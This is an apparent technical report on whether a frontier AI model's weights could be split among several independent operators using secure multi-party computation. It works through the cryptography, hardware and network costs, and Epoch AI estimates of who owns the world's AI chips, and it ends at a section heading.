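# How Many Independent Operators Could Hold Shares of a Frontier AI Model's Weights

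## Splitting a model's weights among separate operators

A trained AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or alter the model. Companies that train frontier models (the most capable of their day) often run them on another company's machines, usually a cloud provider's, which gives that company the weights too. With weight splitting, the owner instead breaks every weight into several random-looking pieces, called weight shares, and gives each piece to a different company. The companies run the model together, each computing only on its own shares, and none of them sees a weight. This is a use of secure multi-party computation (MPC), a family of protocols that let several parties compute on data none of them can read. Andrew Yao introduced MPC in 1982, and organisations have since used it for small jobs such as a Danish sugar-beet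 auction and a study of pay in Boston.

Splitting the weights protects them only as long as the companies holding the pieces don't put them back together. The owner therefore needs companies with no reason, and no easy way, to cooperate without its knowledge. The number of such companies depends on who owns AI chips and who owes money to whom, and little on cryptography.

### Why the host normally has the weights

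Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the ordinary arrangement, in which a model owner has the weights, a user has a question, and a service provider has the machines. To produce an answer, the machines multiply the user's input by the weights, so they need the actual values. Encrypting the weights on disk or on the network doesn't protect them during use. The owner mostly has to trust the provider. Zhao and Fang (2026), in *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference*, write that owners store their weights on third-party servers "counting on their pledge".

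Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose protecting the weights with a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a chip whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. The complete weights would still be in one company's building, protected by one chip design. Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, note that researchers have repeatedly broken into such regions, often through side channels (signals such as timing that reveal what a chip is doing). Splitting the weights requires the owner to trust that several companies will not collude, rather than to trust the chip. An owner could also use both methods.

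### How a weight becomes shares

The simplest method is additive secret sharing, which *An Introduction to Secret-Sharing-Based Secure Multiparty Computation* (Escudero, 2022) describes for any number of parties. Suppose two operators share a weight of 37. (Real weights are fractions, which the protocols first scale and round to whole numbers.) All arithmetic is modulo 1,000, so only the last three digits count. The owner picks a random number between 0 and 999, say 614, and gives it to operator A. Operator B gets 37 − 614 = −577, which is 423 modulo 1,000. Adding the two shares recovers the weight, since 614 + 423 = 1,037, which is 37 modulo 1,000.

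Operator B learns nothing about the weight from its share, 423. The weight could still be any number from 0 to 999, because each possible weight matches exactly one value of A's share, and all of those values were equally likely. This is true no matter how much computing power B has.

To split the number 37 among three operators, the owner picks two random shares, say 614 and 802, and computes the third: 37 − 614 − 802 = −1,379, which is 621 modulo 1,000. Any two operators who combine their shares still learn nothing about the 37. Recovering it takes all three shares.

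Addition is easy because the operators don't need to exchange messages. Suppose the user splits an input of 5 into 250 for operator A and 755 for operator B. A adds its two shares and gets 864, and B adds its own and gets 178. Those results sum to 1,042, which becomes 42 after dropping the thousands digit, and 42 is 37 + 5.

Multiplying the shared numbers is harder. Modulo 1000, 37 × 5 equals (614 + 423) × (250 + 755), which expands into four terms. A can compute 614 × 250 alone, and B can compute 423 × 755 alone. But 614 × 755 and 423 × 250 each need one number from A and one from B, and if A simply sends 614 to B, B can add it to 423 and recover the weight.

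The standard solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers *a* and *b* that neither operator knows, and their product *c*. All three are prepared in advance and split into shares like the other values.

| | True value | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight *x* | 37 | 614 | 423 |
| Input *y* | 5 | 250 | 755 |
| Random *a* | 210 | 900 | 310 |
| Random *b* | 444 | 71 | 373 |
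| *c* = *ab* | 240 | 655 | 585 |
| Result *xy* | 185 | 219 | 966 |

Each operator subtracts its share of *a* from its share of *x*, and its share of *b* from its share of *y*. They send each other the results and add them up, so that both now know *d* = *x* − *a* = 827 and *e* = *y* − *b* = 561. These are safe to reveal, because a random number that nobody knows masks each secret. Since *x* = *a* + *d* and *y* = *b* + *e*,

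*xy* = *ab* + *db* + *ea* + *de* = *c* + *db* + *ea* + *de*.

Every value on the right is either public or already in shares. Each operator multiplies its share of *b* by *d* and its share of *a* by *e*, then adds both results to its share of *c*. One operator, here A, also adds *de*. A ends up with 219 and B with 966, which sum to 1,185, or 185 modulo 1,000. This equals 37 × 5, and the operators can use it in the next step because it is still in shares.

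For a language model, the operators do the same with whole matrices at a time. They must exchange messages at every layer, and a step that needs the previous result has to wait for those messages. They also need fresh random values for each multiplication, because if one mask covered two different weights, anyone could subtract one published value from the other and learn the difference between the weights.

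The operators can make the triples jointly, using a computationally intensive form of encryption that permits arithmetic on encrypted numbers, or they can get them from a dealer, a party that prepares and distributes the material. Many fast systems assume a dealer. The dealer knows *a*, every operator knows *d*, and *a* + *d* is the weight, so the dealer and any one operator can together recover the weights, however many other operators there are. An outside dealer therefore has to be independent of all the operators, which leaves one fewer independent organisation to serve as an operator. The model owner could act as dealer, since it already has the weights, but it would have to supply new material for every query.

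### Hiding weights is a stricter use than hiding prompts

Most published work has an aim other than splitting weights among operators. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) audits 62 systems for running language models and related models under cryptographic protection. It sorts their aims into hiding the user's input from the server, hiding the server's weights from the user, and doing both. All three aims assume a server that already has the model. In Zhao and Fang's system, for instance, the two parties are the user and the model provider, which keeps its own weights. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) does use two non-colluding servers, but only the user's data is secret, and the weights are public unless stated otherwise.

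If both operators know that the weight is 37, each can multiply its share of the input by 37 without exchanging messages or using a triple. A gets 250, B gets 935, and the sum is again 185. If the weight itself is split into shares, each multiplication needs the full procedure above.

A few systems split the model. *SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) keeps a pool of small language models on two servers, each holding a share of every model's weights. *Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026) lets several organisations each split a model among all of them, so that they can combine predictions without showing one another their weights. These models are small compared with the largest production models, which have more than a trillion parameters (individual weights). The largest model that Das and colleagues found under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion.

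### The threshold

The threshold, *t*, is the largest number of operators who can pool their shares without learning the weights. For *n* operators, *t* depends on the type of protocol.

| Arrangement | Operators *n* | Threshold *t* | Who can rebuild the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers | 2 | 1 | Both together |
| Three servers, honest majority | 3 | 1 | Any two |
| Five servers, honest majority | 5 | 2 | Any three |
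| All but one may collude | *n* | *n* − 1 | Only all *n* together |

An honest-majority protocol is safe as long as fewer than half the operators collude. If the owner moves from two servers to three under such a protocol, it still takes only two colluding operators to recover the weights, and there are now three pairs who could do so instead of one. The protocol is faster, however, because operators can multiply without the computationally heavy encryption that Escudero describes as unavoidable when there is no honest majority. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a survey, reports that the systems with more than two parties assume an honest majority.

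Protocols that keep the weights secret even if all but one operator collude gain more protection from each operator, but they slow down as operators join. Seo and colleagues timed one such protocol on an image classifier of about a million parameters, simulating all the operators on one laptop with no network between them. One prediction took 0.47 seconds with two operators, 1.2 with three, 1.8 with four and 3.3 with five, compared with about half a millisecond without any protection.

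Even an owner willing to pay for that is limited by the number of independent operators available. Withstanding collusion among any three companies requires four operators under an all-but-one protocol and seven under an honest-majority protocol. If the market has only five independent operators, the number of colluders the owner can withstand, *t*, is at most 4 under the first protocol and 2 under the second. Using one of the five as an outside dealer lowers these limits to 3 and 1.

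All of this assumes that operators follow the protocol and only inspect the data they handle, which cryptographers call semi-honest behaviour. An operator who cheats may be able to learn secret data without colluding with another. In Escudero's example, three parties compute (*x*₁ × *x*₂) × *x*₃. One of them enters zero as its own *x*₁ and introduces an error into the first multiplication. The output is then the error times *x*₃, so the cheating party can work out *x*₃. Some protocols detect this by attaching check values to the shares, which adds overhead. Without these checks, *t* overstates the protection, particularly if an operator can also open a user account and see the model's outputs.

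### The non-collusion assumption

The non-collusion assumption is that no more than *t* share holders will pool their shares. *Secure Computation and Trustless Data Intermediaries in Data Spaces* (2024) identifies this assumption as what the security of MPC mainly depends on and as the reason deployment is hard. In *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) observe that many academic papers simply assume that non-colluding servers exist.

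Papers that defend the assumption that operators won't collude tend to cite business reasons. *P²RAG* (2026), which describes a system for searching private documents, repeats a list from Microsoft researchers: collusion may be physically infeasible, too expensive, illegal or against the parties' commercial interests, and attackers who break into different systems may be unable to coordinate. *Pura* (2025), which describes a face-recognition system, goes further and treats collusion as unrealistic, because the system's two servers belong to competing cloud companies and any company that colluded would leave evidence in its competitor's hands.

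This protection is only as strong as the competition between the operators. Two cloud companies can compete for customers while one rents machines from the other, or while both depend on the same supplier for funding. Cloud companies also have more reason to collude over a frontier model's weights, which cost a fortune to produce and would be worth a great deal to a rival, than over a stranger's face, which is worth little to them. And "collusion" in the mathematical sense includes a single group of hackers breaking into both companies and pooling the shares, which requires no deal between the managements.

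*Silent Guardians* (2026) suggests hosting the two halves on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds without telling either company about the other. That suits its protocol, in which the servers never exchange messages. Operators who multiply shared weights exchange messages constantly, so each could probably work out where the other half is.

### What counts as one operator

An operator here is an organisation that stores and processes a share of the weights on machines it controls. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a guide for builders of confidential AI services, describes a similar role, the "platform operator", which runs the physical host, its firmware, network and storage, and should not see unencrypted weights.

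Putting shares on separate machines or in separate cloud accounts does not make their operators separate. Some deployments put the parties in different accounts in the same data centre, but Liu and colleagues do not consider this true distributed trust, because one malicious employee of the cloud company could read both parties' memory. Escudero makes the same point mathematically, noting that colluding parties can be thought of as different identities of a single entity. A hundred machines under one operator therefore count as one operator, and an owner who spreads three shares across them has in effect given that operator the weights.

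Separate legal entities may not be independent either. Two subsidiaries of one parent have separate names and contracts, but the parent can instruct both. In a three-server scheme that relies on an honest majority, a parent that controls two servers can break the scheme's security. In a five-operator protocol that tolerates all but one operator being corrupt, the same overlap would only reduce the number of independent parties that must collude from five to four.

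An owner who rents virtual machines from two unrelated clouds has two operators, but Dauterman and colleagues point out that whoever set up the machines still has administrative control over both. An attacker who steals those credentials gets every share. They consider it better to have different organisations administer the servers, but this is slow to set up. When Mozilla began collecting Firefox usage statistics this way, it ran one server, and the Internet Security Research Group, the public-benefit corporation behind the certificate service Let's Encrypt, ran the other. Meta reported that bringing each new advertiser into its own two-party advertising tool initially took months. Those systems computed statistics, and the partner needed far less hardware than an AI company does.

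### Who might hold a share

A few types of company could conceivably do this for a frontier model. Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud and internet companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Resellers sell time on machines that another company runs, so a reseller and its supplier count as one operator. Data-centre landlords provide the building, power and cooling, while their tenants install and control the machines. A landlord is therefore not normally an operator, though it can physically reach every tenant's hardware.

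Fewer operators are available as models grow. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) note in *Cascade* that fewer and fewer parties have the computing resources to run large language models at all. Operators working on shares need even more resources for the same model. A useful operator must be capable, with enough memory, chips and network capacity to keep up its part of the computation. It must also be unaffiliated with the other share holders, with no ties of ownership, finance or commercial dependence that would let one company pressure another.

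## What each operator needs in memory, chips and network

Each operator that holds a share of a model's weights needs enough memory to store as many numbers as the full model has weights, and does more arithmetic than one company would do to run the model alone. With current protocols, the operators also exchange thousands of rounds of messages for each token (a word or piece of a word) that a large model produces.

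Nobody has published a system that runs a frontier model on split weights. The requirements here are therefore extrapolations from much smaller models, and some could be wrong by a factor of ten.

### The size of a share

When the owner split the weight 37 into 614 and 423, a two-digit number became two three-digit numbers. The owner splits every weight in the model this way, so each operator's share has one number per weight, and each number is at least as long as the weight it hides.

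In practice, a share of a weight is much longer than the weight itself. Companies often round weights to 4 bits each before running a model, but a share must also be long enough for the results of the calculation. The operators do all their arithmetic modulo one fixed number, so a sum that grows past that number wraps around and comes out wrong, and a single output of one layer adds up thousands of products. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024), a two-party system for language models, needed 48 bits per number to match the normal accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 models. Many systems use 64 bits, which computers handle conveniently.

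The memory for a model is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight to give bytes. For one trillion parameters:

| What the operator holds | Bits per weight | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copy of the model | 4 | 0.5 TB |
| One 48-bit share | 48 | 6 TB |
| One 64-bit share | 64 | 8 TB |
| Two 64-bit shares | 128 | 16 TB |

The last row applies to a common three-server design, which *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses. The owner splits each weight into three pieces and gives each server two of them. If the pieces are 614, 802 and 621, the first server gets 614 and 802, the second gets 802 and 621, and the third gets 621 and 614. Each server lacks one piece, but any two together have all three.

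The extra memory makes multiplication easier. Multiplying a weight in three pieces by an input in three pieces produces nine small products, and at least one server already has both numbers needed for each. Each server computes three of the products, adds them together with a random mask, and sends the result to a neighbour. The masks cancel out across the three servers. The servers need no Beaver triples and therefore no dealer.

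Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a current server rack, has 72 AI chips with 288 GB of memory each, or 20.7 TB in total. The ordinary copy of the trillion-parameter model fits on two of these chips. One 64-bit share takes 28 chips, and two shares take 56. The remaining chips have to hold the working data, including stored results from earlier in each conversation, which are also in shares and take more memory than usual. So one rack per operator is about enough for a trillion-parameter model. A five-trillion-parameter model would need two racks for one share or four racks for two shares, before counting any working data.

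An operator whose share is purely random can save storage by keeping only a short seed and regenerating the share from it when needed. But regenerating 8 TB of numbers on every pass through the model takes time, and at least one operator must still store a full-size share.

### Arithmetic on shares

AI chips get most of their speed from 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. Their fast matrix units don't multiply 64-bit whole numbers directly, but a program can combine smaller multiplications to do so, as in long multiplication. Each 64-bit number consists of eight 8-bit pieces, so multiplying two of them gives 64 partial products. Of these, 28 affect only bits beyond the 64th, which the operators discard, leaving 36 small multiplications for every large one. Each server in the three-server design also does two matrix multiplications where an ordinary host does one, which brings the total to 72 small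 multiplications.

When a model answers a single user, the chips usually spend more time reading weights from memory than multiplying them, so the penalty is closer to the ratio of the sizes, which is 16 for one share and 32 for two.

Shorter numbers would help a lot. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a user's computer sends masked inputs to a server that runs a publicly available model. The server does the matrix multiplications, and the user's computer does the steps between them. Because the user's computer converts the numbers back to ordinary fractions each time, they never grow, and 31 bits are enough, a length that graphics chips handle natively.

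Operators who hold split weights can't do this, because none of them may see the results between layers, even if the owner doesn't mind them reading users' prompts. A layer's outputs are sums of its inputs times its weights, so anyone who sees enough inputs and outputs can find the weights by solving simultaneous equations. For a layer that takes in 7,168 numbers, about 7,168 sufficiently different tokens are enough, and a few long documents would provide them.

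Operators also have to compute functions that aren't built from addition and multiplication. The simplest one replaces negative numbers with zero, but an operator holding only 614 or only 423 can't tell whether the hidden number is negative. Zhao and Fang attribute most of the delay in secure inference to these non-linear functions. A few values inside language models are far larger than the rest, and Zhao and Fang used this to make two of the functions about twice as fast and a third more than five times as fast.

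Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PermLLM*, took the riskier shortcut of shuffling the hidden values into a random order and letting one party compute the function on them openly, assuming that thousands of shuffled numbers reveal almost nothing. Their system produced a token from a six-billion-parameter model in about 3 seconds over a connection with a 10-millisecond round trip. Ritual's *Privacy Challenges in the Age of Open Weights Large Language Models*, a company blog post, reports an attack that decodes such shuffled values almost perfectly within minutes. The attack targets prompts, but an owner with valuable weights would still be unwise to rely on shuffling.

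Without such shortcuts, the total slowdown is large. Gupta and colleagues timed a seven-billion-parameter model at 0.37 seconds in ordinary use and 27 seconds in their system, 73 times as long.

### Models that use only some of their weights

Most of the largest models save computation by using only some of their parameters for each token. In these mixture-of-experts models, a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters in 61 layers. Each of its expert layers has 384 experts and uses eight of them per token, so a token passes through only about 32 billion parameters.

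If the operators mustn't learn which experts the router picked, the simplest solution is to run every expert and secretly discard the unwanted results. For Kimi K2, that means about 31 times as many multiplications. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecMoE* that this cancels the saving that led engineers to choose the design. Their alternative multiplies every expert's weights by a hidden 1 or 0 and adds up the results, which leaves the chosen expert's weights in encrypted form, so only that expert has to run. With it, a model 63 times larger took 15.2 times as long. The computer still reads every expert's weights but does much less computation with most of them.

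Other researchers avoid reading all the parameters. Zhang and colleagues keep the router's choice in shares and retrieve only the chosen parameters through oblivious transfer, a protocol for fetching an item without revealing which one. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) even out the number of tokens each expert receives so that the loads don't reveal the routing.

The routing can reveal a lot about the input. *CipherGenome* (2026) describes an encrypted system for analysing DNA with a mixture-of-experts model. A simple classifier, given only the number of tokens sent to each expert, picked the right source genome out of 16 in 54.9% of cases, against 6.25% by chance. Padding every expert's load to match the busiest one in its layer cut this to 8.9% and multiplied the volume of data sent by 1.38. Hiding the counts completely took 2.71 times the resources of not hiding them.

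All of these leaks concern the user's input. Ordinary hosts can read that anyway, so an owner who only wants to protect the weights could let the operators see which experts each token uses. Each visible choice would reveal a little about the router's weights, but the experts contain nearly all of the model. The owner's decision about what to keep secret therefore changes the work per token by a factor of up to 31.

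### Measurements from a fast two-server system

FuseFSS, Ma and colleagues' two-server system, gives some of the best recent figures. Like Sigma, it uses function secret sharing, in which a dealer splits a function, rather than a number, into two keys.

Suppose the hidden number is 37 and the operators want to know whether it is negative. In arithmetic modulo 1,000, the numbers from 500 to 999 represent negative numbers, so the operators need to test whether the hidden number is 500 or more. The dealer has picked a random mask, say 210, and the operators reveal only the sum, 247. Each operator then applies its own key to 247, without exchanging any messages, and gets a random-looking bit. The two bits together give the answer, but neither operator knows it.

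FuseFSS reduces each non-linear function to a few such comparisons and a lookup. It divides the function's input range into intervals and approximates the function in each interval by a simple formula. The comparisons and the lookup give the operators shares of the right formula's coefficients without showing them which interval applied. Each key works for only one calculation, because every hidden value needs a fresh mask.

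Ma and colleagues gave each server one workstation graphics chip and processed one input at a time:

| Model | Parameters | Input tokens | Run time | Single-use keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 128 | 1.1 s | 14 GB |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 128 | 5.1 s | 66 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 64 | 8.9 s | 134 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 64 | 10.6 s | 160 GB |

The run time covers one pass through the model, but a chatbot needs a pass for every token of its reply. The later passes are smaller if the operators keep their earlier results. Traffic was 0.9 GB for BERT-base and 3.9 GB for GPT-Neo.

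The keys are far larger than the traffic. For the 7B model, they did not fit in the graphics chip's memory, so the servers had to stream them from main memory. They took up about 48 GB, plus about 1.4 GB per input token. The fixed 48 GB is about 7 bytes per weight, which suggests that it consists mostly of masks for the weights and would grow with the model. Ma and colleagues treat weights as public unless stated otherwise, but their method for non-linear functions also works with split weights. The LLaMA timings may therefore already include much of the time needed to hide the weights.

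### The dealer's workload

These run times exclude the dealer's work. In the LLaMA-7B run with 64 tokens, the dealer took another 5.1 seconds to generate the keys, more than half as long as the run itself. Using Beaver triples instead would not reduce the dealer's work. For each weight matrix, the dealer would have to multiply a random matrix of the same size by a random stand-in for the input, which takes as much multiplication as running the model.

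An outside dealer needs substantial computing power and must be independent of the operators. Dong and colleagues classify two-server systems that use a dealer, such as Sigma, as three-party systems. A model owner could act as the dealer, but an owner with enough chips for that could probably run the model without the operators.

If the dealer sent new masks for the weights of a trillion-parameter model with each query, those masks alone would add about 8 TB of traffic per query. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by giving each weight one permanent mask. The parties reveal the masked weight once, and only the inputs get new masks. Reusing a weight's mask is safe because the weight never changes, so the masked value stays the same and reveals nothing further. However, an operator that keeps the masked weights alongside its own 64-bit shares needs 16 TB of memory instead of 8, as much as a server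 in the three-server design.

### Adding operators

A larger group of operators can withstand more collusion, but the shares don't get smaller as the group grows. Under the simple additive method, each new operator needs another 8 TB. Extending the three-server design to five operators, so that any two can collude without learning the weights, takes 48 TB per operator, because the owner has to split each weight into ten pieces and give each operator six. Shamir's secret sharing, which uses points on a curve as shares, needs only one share per operator.

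Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *SMASH* that existing protocols that withstand cheating operators send an amount of data for non-linear functions that rises with the square of the number of operators. Going from three operators to six would roughly quadruple it. In their SMASH protocol, this traffic rises only in proportion to the number of operators, so each one sends about the same amount when more join. They report run times up to 18.9 times shorter than those of earlier such protocols, and up to 103 times less traffic. SMASH also limits how many times operators must wait for one another, so its speed depends less on the distance between them.

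This makes groups of five or six operators look more plausible than they did a year ago. But Sigma and FuseFSS are both built for exactly two operators. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses function secret sharing with three parties, and it detects cheating while running at speeds comparable to systems that don't. It was tested on BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards.

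### The largest models so far

Researchers have run much larger models when they needed less secrecy. Merbaum and colleagues let a laptop use the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 on a remote server and check that the server ran it correctly, but the weights are public and the server sees the prompt. In *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026) run Llama 2-70B on two servers that mustn't collude, with no extra work for the servers. The weights are again public, and only the prompt is secret. MOSAIC, which Merbaum and colleagues compare with their own system, hides a 72-billion-parameter model from the chips that do most of the computation. It relies on a trusted chip to mask the data, so its security depends on that chip rather than on several companies staying independent.

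Sigma reached 13 billion parameters, with a run time of 38 seconds, but one of its two parties owns the model.

The largest published run in which no server knows the weights appears to be PUMA's run of LLaMA-7B. Dong and colleagues suggest putting the three servers with different cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which is very close to what a frontier developer would want. PUMA took just under five minutes to produce one token from an eight-token prompt. Judging by the FuseFSS results, better protocols and graphics chips could cut this to seconds. Even so, a trillion-parameter model is about 140 times larger than LLaMA-7B, and Shen and colleagues put the gap between private systems and practical model sizes at up to a hundredfold.

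### Distance between sites

Operators who share a calculation spend much of their time waiting for messages. Ma and colleagues estimate the run time on a real network by adding computing time, data transfer time, and the number of message rounds multiplied by the round-trip delay. For BERT-base, they project 3.4 seconds on a local network with a 0.5-millisecond delay, and 9.9 seconds on a wider network with a 4-millisecond delay and less bandwidth.

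These projections give about 1,100 rounds for BERT-base, which has 12 layers, and 2,200 for BERT-large, which has 24, or 93 per layer in both cases. At that rate, a model with 61 layers, like Kimi K2, would need about 5,700 rounds for each token. The table shows how long the operators would wait, excluding time for computing and data transfer. The shortest and longest delays are those of the two networks on which Gupta and colleagues tested Sigma. Light in a fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, which limits how far apart the sites can be.

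| Round-trip delay | Greatest possible distance | Waiting per token | Waiting for a 500-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 ms | 5 km | 0.3 s | 2.4 minutes |
| 0.5 ms | 50 km | 2.8 s | 24 minutes |
| 4 ms | 400 km | 23 s | 3.2 hours |
| 60 ms | 6,000 km | 5.7 minutes | 2 days |

Better protocols could make these times much shorter. PermLLM takes 3 seconds per token at a delay of 10 milliseconds, so it can use at most 300 rounds for the whole model, though it achieves this by revealing shuffled values. Operators can also process many users' tokens in the same rounds, so delay limits each user's speed more than the total output.

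For now, operators who want to offer anything like a normal chat service need sites in the same metropolitan area, preferably on the same campus. That excludes many companies that own plenty of chips. A cloud company with one site in rural Texas and another in Norway can't pair either with a competitor's site in Virginia. Putting the sites close together also makes it easier for an outsider to obtain all the shares, since one court or government could demand them.

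### One copy or a public service

How large an operator has to be depends mostly on how many people will use the model. Take a model of Kimi K2's shape, in the three-server design with two 64-bit shares each. For a single copy that serves a few users, memory is the limit:

racks per operator = parameters × 16 bytes × 1.25 ÷ 20.7 TB

The factor of 1.25 adds 25% for working data. This is a guess, and it would be too low for many long conversations. A model with one trillion parameters needs 20 TB of memory, which takes one rack of 72 chips. A model with five trillion needs five racks, or 360 chips. Each rack costs a few million dollars. For comparison, Merbaum and colleagues cite an estimate of $0.55–1 million for a cluster that runs Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, in the ordinary way.

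For a public service, the limit is the number of tokens per second:

chips per operator = peak tokens per second × slowdown ÷ tokens per second that one chip normally produces

Suppose that 10 million people each receive 5,000 tokens a day, and that peak demand is twice the average. The peak is then about 1.2 million tokens per second. If one chip normally produces 1,000 tokens per second across all its users, an ordinary host needs about 1,200 chips.

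The slowdown is the least certain number here, because nobody has measured it for a large model with many simultaneous users. Gupta and colleagues' factor of 73 comes from a single input on a small model. Much of the running time was spent waiting for messages and moving keys, and a busy service could use part of that time to process other users' requests. But their model had no experts, so the factor doesn't include the work of hiding which experts are used. A slowdown factor between 10 and 1,000 seems reasonable.

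The network requirements also come from scaling up Sigma and FuseFSS. Sigma's traffic was 94 MB per token for Llama 2-7B and 148 MB for Llama 2-13B, and it grew in proportion to the number of layers times their width. By the same rule, a model with Kimi K2's shape would need about 0.3 GB per token if the operators run only the chosen experts. FuseFSS's keys would grow to about 4.6 GB per token, even with permanent masks for the weights.

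| | One copy, 10 tokens per second in total | Service for 10 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per operator, slowdown of 10 | 72 | 12,000 |
| Chips per operator, slowdown of 73 | 72 | 84,000 |
| Chips per operator, slowdown of 1,000 | 72 | 1.2 million |
| Traffic between operators | 3 GB per second | 360 TB per second |
| Keys from a dealer, if the protocol uses one | 46 GB per second | 5,300 TB per second |

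Ordinary data-centre links can carry the traffic for the single copy. The service's traffic would fill roughly a hundred pairs of optical fibres, at 30 terabits per second per pair. Neighbouring sites could lay that much dedicated fibre, at considerable expense. The flow of keys would be about 15 times larger than the service's traffic, so a service of this size almost certainly needs a protocol without a dealer. The three-server design is the obvious candidate, but it lets any two operators rebuild the weights.

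A single copy is within reach of any organization that can buy a few racks and install them in the right city, including a small neocloud, a university or a bank. It would suit an owner with a few valuable uses for the model and users who don't mind waiting. Running the service at a slowdown of 73 would take three operators with 84,000 recent chips each, all close together and free for this job. The total is about 250,000 chips, compared with the 1,200 that do the same work now.

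## Who owns the world's AI chips

Three operators with 84,000 spare chips each would be hard to find, because a few companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71% of global AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In a notice about its ownership data, Epoch AI gave the share as about two-thirds, up from about 60%, so the figure could be off by a few points.

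The estimates are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI converts each chip by dividing the maximum number of 8-bit calculations the chip can do per second by the same figure for Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 can do 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total |
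|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | 3.4 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11.5% |
| Oracle | 1.0 million | 5% |
| Chinese companies, together | 1.0 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4.3% |
| SpaceX (through xAI) | 0.55 million | 2.8% |
| Tesla | 0.12 million | 0.6% |
| Everyone else | 3.3 million | 16% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the others. Google leads because it designs its own chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Without them, Google would own about as much AI computing power as Oracle.

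Epoch left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data weren't final, and the 2025 figures are quickly going out of date. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the amount sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, everything in the table will make up less than 40% of the stock by the end of 2026.

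### How the estimates work

Companies rarely say how many AI chips they own. Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each maker has sold, mostly from the maker's revenue and average prices, and then divides them among the buyers.

Nvidia told investors that about half of its data-centre revenue came from its four or five largest customers, and financial analysts have estimated how much of that half came from each company. The research firm Omdia, for example, estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's AI chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Several such estimates combined suggest that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024, Meta for 11%, and Amazon and Google for 8% each.

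Epoch then checks these shares against capital spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia would have received a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was spending more on AI, so Epoch raised the share to about 13%. Oracle spent about half as much as Meta, but it leases its buildings and puts nearly all its capital into equipment. Epoch therefore gave it 7–8% of Nvidia's sales, rather than the 6% its total spending would suggest.

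A last adjustment covers price. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a discount *d*, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average dollar by a factor of

(1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*).

With half the market and a 10% discount, the factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06.

The estimate for CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, rests on firmer evidence. CoreWeave disclosed that it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip, including the rest of the server. Epoch used that ratio to estimate the number of chips from the power capacity CoreWeave reported each quarter in 2025. At plausible rental prices, a fleet of that size would have earned $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

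The hyperscalers' individual shares are much less certain. Most of the analysts' figures date from 2024 or early 2025, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. The best evidence on who was buying therefore predates the delivery of most of the chips in the table. Epoch has so little evidence to distinguish Amazon's 2025 purchases from Google's that it treats the two companies alike. Its figures for AMD, a smaller chip maker, extend one firm's 2024 estimates into 2025, and Meta's share of those chips could be from 30% to 60%.

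Some of the chips weren't running yet. Makers record a sale when they deliver to the next company in the supply chain, often a server assembler, and installation takes further weeks or months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if chips start running one quarter after the recorded sale, and 12 million if they take two quarters.

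The unit is a poor guide for splitting weights because it measures arithmetic, and an operator running a single copy of a model mainly needs memory. Epoch AI notes that chips with the same rating can differ in memory and software, and that the conversion suits training better than other work.

Epoch AI defines ownership loosely and tries to show who controls the chips, whoever holds the legal title. This is close to what a model owner needs. Epoch credits rented chips to the cloud company and jointly owned chips to the technology company that uses them. For instance, it counts the chips in SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre as SpaceX's, although outside investors own part of the data centre.

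### Owners outside the five

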